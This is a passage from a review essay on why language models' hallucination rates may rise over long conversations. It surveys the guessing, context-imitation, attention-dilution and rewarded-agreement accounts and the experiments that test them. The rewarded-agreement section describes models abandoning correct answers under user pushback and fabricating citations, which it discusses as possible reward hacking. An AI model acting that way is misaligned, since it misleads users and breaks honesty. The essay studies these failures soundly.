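The theory gives a base rate of error but no reason for that rate to rise during a conversation. One version of the first theorem covers prompts, and a conversation history is a long prompt, but the formula doesn't include the turn number. If the tenth question is as obscure as the first, the bound is the same for both, and so is the reward for guessing. Errors could still rise if later questions concern rarer facts, which likely contributes to the rise in *HALLUHARD*. They could also rise if long transcripts are unlike anything in the training data. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the work lists such mismatches as another source of error, but the theory doesn't explain what about a long transcript would cause errors.

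### Objections to the guessing account

Some critics think the account makes hallucination look too easy to fix. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination is built into the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current chatbots. On their view, a transformer has to continue the text, can't detect when it lacks grounds for a claim, and can't decline to answer without outside help. As evidence, they report that an external checker prevented every false answer by comparing claims with a structured database and blocking unsupported ones.

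The checker shows that outside verification works when a suitable database exists. It doesn't rule out reducing guessing through training, since "I don't know" is also a continuation that a model can learn to produce. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate on the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard is hard to reconcile with the claim that incentives only affect style. The two sides also agree more than the title suggests, since the first theorem already makes errors a structural result of pretraining. OpenAI's preprint claims that errors are inevitable only at that stage, and points out that a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate.

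Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. They prove that a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. The proof assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but clearly wrong for arithmetic, where a model can work out a sum it has never seen. For arbitrary facts, the model's only safe options are to repeat what it has read or to abstain.

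*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that abstaining well is hard because even a well-calibrated model may be unable to separate its wrong answers from its right ones. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the wrong answers. In the paper's simulation, a well-calibrated model starts with a 25% error rate. If it withholds its least confident answers until the error rate falls to 5%, it also withholds 52% of its correct ones. The simulated confidence scores rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one 71% of the time, and published methods mostly manage between 70% and 85%. At 85%, the model would still withhold about 28% of its correct answers.

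This seems to me the most serious of the three objections, though it is aimed at the remedy more than the diagnosis.

Stated penalties for wrong answers would make models abstain more, but users would lose many correct answers along with the false ones. Yona and colleagues would rather have models answer when uncertain and hedge honestly, but scoring answers only as right, wrong or "I don't know" can't reward that hedging.

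### How a flat error rate ruins long tasks

A long task is likely to fail for the same reason that a long conversation is likely to contain at least one error. If a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without a mistake with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

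Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the longest task a model can finish with a given success rate *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

*H* is ln(0.5)/ln(0.99), or about 69 steps, for a 50% success rate at 99% accuracy per step. At 99.9% accuracy, *H* is about 693 steps, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task ten times as long. The formula assumes that accuracy never changes and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions only for illustration.

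Under these assumptions, the chance of an error at step 100 is 1%, the same as at step 1. Compounding can therefore explain why long projects fail, but a rise in the error rate per step must have another cause.

### Imitation of the context

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting how a text continues, whatever its quality. A careless writer who has made some mistakes will probably make more, so a good predictor should assign a higher probability to errors after seeing some. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues more generally that models sometimes infer, partially and approximately, the beliefs and aims of whoever produced the text. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) applies a similar idea to truth. It hypothesizes that models group writers with shared features into personas and use these personas to separate true statements from false ones.

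A small calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose careful writers get 1% of their statements wrong, careless writers get 20% wrong, and 95% of writers are careful. Before reading anything, an ideal predictor expects an error rate of about 2%. Then it reads ten statements:

| Errors in the ten statements | Probability that the writer is careless | Expected error rate for the next statement |
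|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 79% | 16% |

Two errors in the conversation history raise the expected error rate about eightfold, while a history without errors lowers it. The imitation account therefore predicts that an accurate history of any length should not raise the error rate and may lower it slightly.

The change should also be abrupt. Each error multiplies the odds that the writer is careless by 20, so the probability stays low at first, climbs steeply and then levels off. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports such S-shaped curves in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as examples of a behaviour accumulate in its context. This supports the updating mechanism in general, but doesn't show that factual errors work the same way.

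*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that training makes the Assistant reliably careful, a few mistakes in the transcript should change the model's predictions much less. In the calculation above, assuming that 99.9% of writers are careful, instead of 95%, lowers the expected error rate after two mistakes from 16% to about 2%.

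The account also implies that obvious mistakes should spread more than subtle ones, because it depends on the model detecting some sign that the earlier statements were wrong. If a model can't distinguish an invented article from a real one, the invention gives it no evidence that the writer is careless. The model may still repeat the article for consistency, but the account gives no reason to expect it to invent others.

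We can't tell from real transcripts whether any of this happens, because errors cluster even when they don't influence each other. Suppose half of all conversations cover easy subjects, with a 1% error rate per reply, and half cover hard ones, with a 20% rate. When the conversations are pooled, 19% of the replies that follow an error will contain an error, compared with 9% of those that follow a correct reply. This difference comes entirely from how hard the subjects are. To test for imitation, an experimenter has to plant the errors and keep the question the same.

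### Attention spread over more text

The third account concerns the amount of text, regardless of whether it is accurate. A transformer uses an operation called attention to carry information from earlier tokens to the point where it is predicting the next one. It gives each available token *i* a relevance score *s*ᵢ, then converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

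The attention weights across all the tokens the operation can reach always add up to one. Each new token receives some weight, however small, which leaves less for the others.

Suppose one token holds the fact the model needs, and its score is 8 points higher than that of every other token. Its weight is then exp(8)/(exp(8) + *n* − 1), where *n* is the total number of tokens:

| Tokens in the context | Weight on the relevant token, 8-point lead | Weight, 13-point lead |
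|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 23% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 3% | 82% |

To hold the weight steady, the lead has to grow by about 2.3 points each time the context becomes ten times longer.

The right-hand column shows why dilution isn't inevitable. If training gives the relevant token a large enough lead, even 100,000 other tokens hardly reduce its weight. A model also runs many attention operations in parallel and in sequence, and a small weight in one of them may be enough to pass the fact on. The formula shows that the weight can shrink with length, but not how much accuracy will fall.

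Dilution should do the most damage when the model has to find the answer in the context. A model can name the capital of Australia without using anything in a hundred-page document about canals, but to report a date from page 12 it has to find the right line. If it misses that line, it may guess. It may also stop following an instruction from the start of the conversation, such as a request to say when it is unsure. Text that resembles the relevant passage should do more harm than unrelated text because its tokens will tend to get higher scores, so five old drafts of a contract could interfere more with a question about the current draft than fifty pages of recipes would.

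A rise in errors under neutral padding would fit this account but not prove it. A model might also handle very long texts badly because it saw few of them in training, and only measurements of attention could distinguish the two explanations.

### Rewarded agreement

The fourth account starts from human raters' preference for agreement. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews the evidence for this preference. When the user is right, a reply that agrees is also accurate. When the user is wrong, whether raters prefer that reply depends on how many of them notice the error.

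Suppose a user disputes a correct answer, and raters choose between a reply that keeps the answer and one that agrees with the user. Say 30% of raters check the facts and always choose the correct reply. The other 70% don't check, and three-quarters of them choose the agreeable reply, so it wins 52.5% of the comparisons. In a standard reward model, the difference in reward between two replies is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. The agreeable reply's reward is therefore higher by ln(0.525/0.475), or about 0.1.

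That is a tiny advantage, but the next stage of training can magnify it. That stage usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving the chat model too far from where it started. In the ideal solution to that problem,

new odds of giving in = old odds × exp(reward advantage / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model gave in 20% of the time before this training, it gives in 65% of the time afterwards with β at 0.05, and 97% of the time with β at 0.02. If half the raters had checked the facts instead of 30%, the agreeable reply would have won only 37.5% of comparisons, and the same training would have almost eliminated capitulation.

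These numbers are invented, but they show that the direction of the effect depends on the raters. That may be partly why the effect of preference training on hallucination "remains debated", as *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) puts it. The same training could reduce common misconceptions, which raters recognise, and encourage false agreement on subjects they can't check.

Raters can reward other qualities besides agreement without checking the answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if a reward model favours length and confidence over accuracy, training will produce detailed fabrications. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Naboulsi looked for signs of this in citations. He put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. A third of the questions had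 no correct citation, so any source a model cited for those had to be false.

Overall, the fabrication rate was 4.8% in models with only pretraining and 56.7% in models with further training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but lowered it in the three pretrained-only models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. This request raised fabrication more than a general request for a longer answer did, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 points in Naboulsi's preregistered analysis. A simple preference model, given surface features of the citations but no information about whether the sources existed, scored the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

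So later training clearly changes how these models respond to a request for sources, but it is unclear whether reward is the reason. Naboulsi had predicted that later training would raise fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest, but it didn't. He also notes that training models to follow instructions could produce the same results, since such models will supply citations when users ask for them. Determining whether reward is responsible would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

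If training rewards a model for agreeing with users, its errors should rise when the user pushes, and in the direction the user is pushing. The reward gives no reason for errors to rise with the turn number alone. The chance that the model gives in at least once also grows with each objection. If it has a 20% chance of giving in each time, it will give in at least once in 67% of conversations with five objections.

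### The predictions side by side

Pushback is the hardest condition to interpret because three of the accounts allow it to change a model's answer. An objection is evidence, so it is reasonable to change an answer that was only a guess. Imitation could also produce concessions, since people in written dialogues often back down when corrected. The clearest sign of rewarded agreement would be a model that abandons facts it otherwise states reliably, and does so more often after preference training than before.

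The table gives the expected change in the error rate per reply, assuming the question and the facts needed to answer it stay the same.

| Account | Longer neutral text | Error-filled history | Pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | No change | No change | More changed answers where the model was unsure, few where it knew the answer |
| Imitation of the context | No change, or a slight fall if the text is accurate | A rise that grows with the number of recognisable errors | Some concessions, as in written dialogues |
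| Attention spread over more text | A rise, mainly when the answer is in the context | The same rise as with an accurate history of equal length | No change beyond the effect of the extra words |
| Rewarded agreement | No change | No change, unless the user has endorsed the errors | A rise towards the user's claim, even on well-known facts |

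## Experiments that change only the length of the text

Of the four accounts above, only the one about attention predicts that error-free padding will raise the error rate, mainly when the answer is somewhere in the text. Tests of this prediction need to distinguish input length (the tokens a model reads before it replies), output length (the tokens in one reply) and number of turns, which don't always grow together. In one experiment described below, 400 turns of trivia took up about 13,000 tokens, which a user could match in a single turn by pasting in a twenty-page report.

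### Padding between the facts and the question

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models usually solve and inserted filler from Paul Graham's essays between the facts and the question. This resembles a chat in which the user returns to something from much earlier. The problems were school maths questions, multiple-choice exam questions, programming exercises and a task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and has to add three of them.

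In a separate run, the models had to recite the facts and the question word for word. Any difference from the original counted as a failure, so a high score means the model could still find everything it needed. The table gives scores for two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, without filler and with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model and task | Correct answers | Exact recitations |
|---|---|---|
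| Llama, exam questions | 63% → 39% | 97% → 97% |
| Llama, adding | 96% → 11% | 100% → 83% |
| Llama, school maths | 88% → 76% | 99% → 89% |
| Mistral, adding | 68% → 2% | 100% → 99% |
| Mistral, exam questions | 54% → 34% | 97% → 69% |

The first and fourth rows are the clearest evidence, because accuracy fell sharply while recitation hardly changed. "Perfect retrieval" overstates the results in the other three rows.

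The paper's summary reports drops of 13.9% to 85% across five models. These are percentage points, and both figures come from the two small models. Mistral lost 13.9 points on exam questions with 7,500 tokens of filler, and Llama lost 85 on adding with 30,000. Du and colleagues tested the other three models, all commercial, with blank filler only, and some of those drops were below the reported range. GPT-4o lost nothing on adding and 7 points on school maths, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school maths. Claude's results are harder to use because two of the four rows are identical, which is probably a copying error.

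These failures are wrong answers, and few if any are fabrications. The exam prompt ends with "The correct option is", so the model has to pick one of four options and can't say that it doesn't know. In the paper's main example, the model contradicted itself but invented nothing. In that problem, x₁ is 100, x₂ equals x₁, and x₃ is x₂ plus 46. After 25,000 blank tokens, the model correctly restated that x₂ is 100, then concluded that it couldn't work out x₃ because it didn't have the value of x₂.

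### Blank and hidden filler

Essays might distract a model as well as lengthen its input, so Du and colleagues also tried replacing them with blank spaces, either between the facts and the question or in front of both. In another test, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but left the distance between the facts and the question unchanged. On exam questions with 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama lost 24 points with essays, 20 with blanks in the middle, 19 with blanks in front and 21 with masking. Because the losses were similar, they concluded that length alone was responsible.

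Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reproduced the masking result on exam questions but disputes what it means. Liu hid one sentence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in filler text and then asked a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for the code. The model answered correctly 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was 32,000 tokens of random words, random numbers or a single repeated sentence, but only 48% to 54% of the time when Liu masked the same filler. The input was equally long in both cases, so masking itself must do some harm. Liu attributes the harm to the gap that masking leaves in the numbering of positions, because the model was never trained on such gaps.

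Blank filler also changes more than the length of the text. The same model scored 59.1% on exam questions with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blanks. Long stretches of blank space are probably much less like a model's training text than ordinary writing is.

Both controls therefore probably overstate the effect of length. The losses with essays remain, and essays are much closer to what people paste into chatbots. Liu didn't test exam questions with more than 4,096 tokens of neutral text, and accepts that length may still harm reasoning. Du and colleagues have good evidence that small models use facts less well when a lot of text follows those facts, but their evidence that length alone causes this is much weaker.

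### Recitation as a remedy

If the facts are still within reach, a model can copy them out and work from the copy. Du and colleagues turned this into a two-step method:

1. The model reads the long text and copies out the passages relevant to the question.
2. A new prompt contains only those passages and the question, and the model answers from that.

The second step is like starting a new chat. With 26,250 tokens of essay filler, the method raised Mistral's score on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. Part of this gain is unrelated to length, since the method also raised the score from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two tests that require finding the right documents among many.

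The method only works if the copying is accurate. The instructions for GPT-4o include "Do not make up documents", but the experiments don't test what happens when the text has no answer to copy. In that case, a model might invent a passage, and the new prompt would then contain the fabrication and no other text to contradict it.

Shortening the input seems to help newer models less. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) cut irrelevant text from inputs while keeping every fact that the answer required. One of its tests scatters simple statements about people moving between rooms among passages from books. With inputs cut to a quarter of their length, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 20% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 33% to 43%. Claude Opus 4.7 (73% both times) and GPT-5.5 (93% and 95%) showed no significant change. The longest inputs had only 32,000 tokens, and a quarter of the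 samples had no filler to begin with, so the test could have missed a small effect on the stronger models.

### Questions about things that aren't there

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), by JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI, is the largest study of length and fabrication. It tested 35 open models using 172 billion tokens. Roig used templates to generate documents from a database of invented facts, so the correct answer to every question is known in advance and a program can score the replies without a human or another model as judge.

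Some questions ask for a fact from one document, and others require the model to combine facts from several. The rest are traps that ask about people or things no document mentions, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. The correct reply to a trap is that the information isn't there. Roig's fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model gets wrong. It is the most direct count of fabrications in the input-length studies covered here.

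The test covered all 35 models with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000, because not every model accepts the longer inputs. The figures below use the temperature at which each model was most accurate.

| Model | Accuracy at 32K / 128K / 200K | Fabrication at 32K / 128K / 200K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95% / 90% / not tested | 6% / 8% / not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94% / 88% / 83% | 7% / 8% / 11% |
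| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% / 58% / not tested | 27% / 31% / not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% / 42% / not tested | 53% / 57% / not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% / 38% / not tested | 42% / 54% / not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% / 44% / not tested | 40% / 32% / not tested |
| GLM 4.6 | 93% / 86% / 38% | 7% / 14% / 72% |

DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate rose only slightly, from 6.35% to 7.71%, and the rise is uncertain because the two figures come from different hardware. On the machines that produced the second figure, the rate at 32,000 tokens was 14.38%. Roig suspects an older version of the software running the model caused this.

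The three larger Llama models in the table each lost more than 25 points of accuracy between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but fabrication caused only a small part of that loss. The published scores imply that trap questions make up about a third of the test. If so, extra fabrication accounts for one or two points of the loss in each of the two large Llama 3.1 models and about four in Llama 3.3. The rest must come from the models failing to find facts or combine them.

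Most other models followed the same pattern. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points, while fabrication rose by a median of just under three points, based on Roig's figures. Fabrication fell in seven of the 26 models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, still became less accurate, so it may have declined to answer more often. Roig writes that fabrication drives much of the decline in accuracy with length. That claim fits most models at 128,000 tokens less well than it fits GLM 4.6 at 200,000, where fabrication accounts for about 22 of the 56 points lost.

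A single model's results can also change a lot between versions of the test. In Roig's earlier *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated answers to 40.9% of trap questions at 32,000 tokens, 9.6% at 128,000 and 15.2% at 200,000. In the later study, its rate at the shortest length was about 7%. GLM 4.6's performance collapsed in both studies, so that result looks more reliable.

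This test changes more than length, because a longer input contains more documents of the same kind, with more names and figures that resemble the ones in the question. Roig tested only open models, so the results are not direct measurements of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Text that resembles the answer

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models with and without such near matches, which it calls distractors. One question asks for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. The text contains the answer, to write every week, but a distractor elsewhere gives the best advice from a college professor, to write every day. Even one distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the text got longer. GPT models often hallucinated, giving confident wrong answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to say that they could find no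 answer, which is not a hallucination. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but its tests are simple and it has published the code.

Liu reports a much larger effect. Accuracy on the secret-code question fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler consisted of similar statements about codes. However, at 32,000 tokens, about 50 of those statements gave the river in the question a different code. The text doesn't indicate which code is intended, so the question has no single right answer, and a model that gives one of the other codes hasn't hallucinated. In shorter texts without such contradictions, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%. Chroma's test is better evidence about distractors because its questions have only one correct answer.

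### Unrelated trivia over 400 turns

In the experiments described so far, models answered questions about something in the long text. *Robustesse des LLM dans les contextes longs, hallucinations et détection* (Jara--Mikolajczak, Lavergne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open models on general-knowledge questions unrelated to the earlier conversation. The models had no documents to consult, so they had to answer from training. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was not on the list of accepted answers. For example, "Bruce" counted as a hallucination when the question asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, which is Walter.

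In one version, each model answered up to 400 questions in a row, with all the earlier questions and its own replies still in the context. They each repeated the run with the questions in several random orders. None of the seven models got noticeably better or worse as the conversation went on. The differences between models were far larger than any change over time. The hallucination rate was about 18% for the best model, Gemma 3 27B, and 76% for the worst, Gemma 3 1B.

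The other version extended the history to as much as 100,000 tokens for models that accept inputs that long. The researchers set aside 100 questions and asked the same ones at each length. This removes the main difficulty in interpreting *HALLUHARD*, where later questions may be harder. Hallucination rates were broadly stable up to 75,000 tokens. At 100,000, two of the smaller models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, hallucinated more, while Gemma 3 12B and 27B did not.

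This is good evidence against a large effect of length on this kind of question, but a small effect could have been missed. With 100 questions, a hallucination rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points at any one length. The turn-by-turn curves are also averages over 20 turns, which could hide a quick rise at the start. Imitation should have its effect there, because the weaker models got about half the questions wrong and their histories would have filled with errors within a few turns. Experiments with controlled error rates test for imitation more directly.

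Jara--Mikolajczak and colleagues also replaced every earlier reply with the correct answer. They expected this to help if a model's own errors were doing harm, but all seven models hallucinated more. The rate rose from 18% to 21% for Gemma 3 27B and from 50% to 61% for Qwen3 4B. Under the imitation account, an accurate history should cause no change or a slight improvement, so this result counts against that account, at least in its simplest form.

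According to the researchers, the reference answers disrupted the model's processing because they didn't match the style, format or knowledge of its own replies. They acknowledge that replacing every reply was too drastic to isolate the effect of correcting errors. A fairer test would correct only the wrong replies and keep the model's usual wording. Until someone runs that test, the result is a reason to doubt that inserting correct answers always helps, but it is hardly evidence that a model benefits from its own mistakes.

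These errors are mostly wrong guesses at real facts. They count as hallucinations, but a wrong first name for an actor is a much smaller invention than a nonexistent court case. The prompt also never told the models they could decline to answer, and they rarely did. The guessing account predicts flat rates like these when the questions don't get harder.

### Long replies

A single reply can become less reliable as it goes on, even in the first turn of a chat. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries were up to 30% as long as the document. One model split each summary into individual facts, and another scored each fact from 0 to 1 by how strongly the document supported it. The table gives the average score for each fifth of the long summaries.

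| Model and document length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Scores fell towards the end in most models and on all four kinds of document. Mistral was the exception, and its last fifth was often as good as the rest, though not with the longest documents.

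The length of the document doesn't explain the decline. In short summaries of 100 to 200 words, the drop at the end was about the same for documents of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. In the long summaries, output length grew with document length, so their effects can't be separated.

Scores for summaries written by people dipped in the middle but recovered by the end, so the decline is not simply a feature of summaries in general. The scoring may exaggerate the decline, though, because the checker compares each fact with one piece of the document at a time, and a summary often ends with a general conclusion that no single passage supports. A score of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that 39% of the statements are false. The low-scoring statements will include fabrications and distortions of real passages, but some may be fair conclusions.

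*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists three reasons why longer answers might contain more errors. Earlier errors could spread, the growing text could become harder to handle, or the model could run out of facts that it knows well. Running out of facts is more plausible for an essay written from memory than for a summary, since the document being summarized still has plenty of unused facts. Yang and colleagues found that most models paid more attention to their own output as the summary grew, with Mistral again the exception. This fits the idea that the models make less use of the document as they write, but it is only a correlation.

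The best remedy tested was to summarise the document in chunks and then merge the partial summaries. For 7,000-token documents, this raised Llama's score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75. Like recitation, this method replaces one long task with several shorter ones.

Chroma asked models to copy out a word repeated thousands of times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence. Every model got less accurate as the sequence grew. With 5,000 words to copy, Qwen3-8B stopped copying and wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Input and output grew together in this test, so it doesn't show which of them caused these failures.

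### Whether the answer depends on the long text

Most of the results on input length could be explained by how much the answer depends on the long text. A trivia answer doesn't depend on it at all, so a model could ignore all 75,000 tokens and do just as well. The adding task depends on a few lines near the beginning. Roig's trap questions depend on the whole input, because a model has to check every document to be sure that none of them mentions a person. That may be why GLM 4.6 did so badly on them at 200,000 tokens.

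*HalluWorld* (2026) reports a somewhat similar pattern in sessions where models run commands on a computer. As the number of earlier commands grew, hallucination rose most on questions testing uncertainty and was stable or rose slightly on most others. But longer sessions also contain different material, so this is only loose support.

Among tasks that depended on the text, the large losses came when the model had to calculate with the facts, combine them, or tell them apart from similar ones. Models did better when they mainly had to repeat or follow something they had read. Liu's code question depended on one sentence among 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, and a very small model almost always got it right. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models retained key facts and instructions over hundreds of turns of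 noisy conversation. Late in a long chat, asking a chatbot to repeat a deadline is therefore probably less risky than asking it to work out a schedule from six dates that have changed several times.

The evidence that longer input causes more fabrication, as opposed to wrong answers, is also weaker than these papers' titles suggest. It comes mainly from Roig's trap questions, where fabrication typically rose only slightly up to 128,000 tokens and a few models failed badly at 200,000. Du and colleagues mostly measured reasoning, and Jara--Mikolajczak and colleagues found no general rise in wrong guesses before 100,000 tokens.

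Llama lost 19 points when Du and colleagues put blanks in front of exam questions, even though the questions were intact and the answers didn't depend on the blanks. This still doesn't fit with the trivia experiment, where the models that accept long inputs were largely unaffected by up to 75,000 tokens in front of each question. The most likely explanation is that 30,000 blank tokens are unlike anything a model normally reads, while a history of questions and answers is ordinary. Someone could check this by asking one model two sets of questions after the same long, ordinary conversation, one about general knowledge and the other about what the user said at the start.

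## Experiments that plant errors in the history

In the trivia experiment, errors built up in the history by themselves, so nobody controlled how many there were. Other researchers have put errors there on purpose. Some give a model a wrong answer and then ask the same question again, which tests whether the model copies the answer. Others fill the history with wrong answers to earlier questions and then ask a new one, which tests whether mistakes spread. A model could copy old mistakes without making any new ones, though people often cite these experiments interchangeably. Only a test with new questions can show whether a chatbot that has invented one citation is now more likely to invent others.

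### Snowballing

The research began with errors that models made on their own. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT then available 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third of the questions asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models usually answered "Yes" or "No" before any working, then justified the answer. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave as its reason "13 × 745 = 9677", which is false. When asked in a new chat whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered no.

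For each wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues took the false claim from the model's explanation and asked the model about it separately. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers call this hallucination snowballing, in which a model commits to an answer too early and then supports it with claims it would otherwise reject.

The answers to the senator questions come closest to fabrication. GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but in a separate chat it gave his college as Bowdoin. A false statement therefore doesn't always mean the model lacks the relevant fact.

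The percentages are less reliable than the examples. Every claim in the separate check was false, so "no" was always the right answer, and a model that tended to say no would have scored well even if it could not recognise false claims. The original questions have a similar flaw, because all the numbers were prime and none of the senators or flight routes existed. A model's tendency to give one answer could therefore strongly affect its score.

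When the researchers added "Let's think step by step", the models answered all the senator questions correctly and got at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. Reasoning modes now work step by step by default, so current models would probably get far fewer of these questions wrong. GPT-4's remaining wrong answers nearly always contained a claim that it could reject when asked about it separately, because a mistake in one step can also lead to mistakes in later steps.

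### A running sum with a rewritten history

To find out whether errors cause later errors, an experimenter has to control how many the model sees. Sinha and colleagues, whose formula for long tasks appeared earlier, did this with a very simple task:

1. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99.
2. At each turn the user sends one word. The model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total, without any written reasoning.
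3. The researchers replace the model's earlier replies with totals of their own, a chosen share of which are wrong.
4. They measure how often the model updates the total correctly at turn 100.

The next reply can still be correct after an earlier mistake, because the score depends only on the latest update. Suppose "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the total is 57, but the rewritten history shows 60. If the next word is "doubt", worth −64, the correct update is 60 − 64 = −4.

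The version with no planted errors shows the effect of length. Every total in its history is right, so any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the longer text. The other versions have histories of the same length, so if accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of planted errors rises, the errors must be responsible. Sinha and colleagues found both effects and call the one caused by errors self-conditioning.

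Larger models lost much less accuracy as conversations got longer. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy still fell as the researchers planted more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this drop comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at continuing a pattern, including one that contains wrong totals.

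This is the clearest evidence for the imitation account, which predicts that errors will rise with the number of recognisable mistakes in the text. When most of the totals are wrong, though, the model may instead be revising its idea of the task, since ninety-nine wrong totals are fair evidence that the task is something other than addition. A few scattered errors wouldn't suggest this.

Reasoning mode removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh, and it didn't refer back to its old answers in its new thinking. Gemma 3 models given a history of worked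 steps still did worse as the planted errors in those steps increased, so writing out the steps was not enough on its own.

A wrong total is an arithmetic mistake, and the task gives a model no chance to invent a source or an event. Sinha and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in published records of AI agents failing at more realistic tasks. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on research questions, 33% on a shopping task and 48% on simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning. They searched for agents that kept repeating their mistakes, but an agent might also do that because it doesn't know how to do the task.

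### Wrong drafts of the same problem

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed models failed attempts at a problem before asking them to solve it. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition maths, two tests of academic knowledge, a test of reading code and a number puzzle. Because of cost, they tested the three commercial models only on the competition maths.

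For each task, the researchers collected attempts by three strong open models and kept the problems on which these models gave at least two right and two wrong answers. They tested every model on each problem alone, with one wrong draft, and with two wrong drafts. Each draft was a complete worked solution without the thinking behind it. They prompted the models to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then give a full solution.

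A wrong draft had a small and uncertain effect on GPT-5 but a very large one on the weaker GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. On the 2025 AIME, a US school maths competition, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score from 87.5% to 81.7% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 51.9% to 18.8%. Only 13 of the 30 problems qualified, and each model tried each one 16 times, so GPT-5's drop amounts to 12 of 208 attempts. On the other three maths sets, GPT-5's score changed by between −6 and +1 points. GPT-OSS-20B lost between 27 and 38 points on all four sets.

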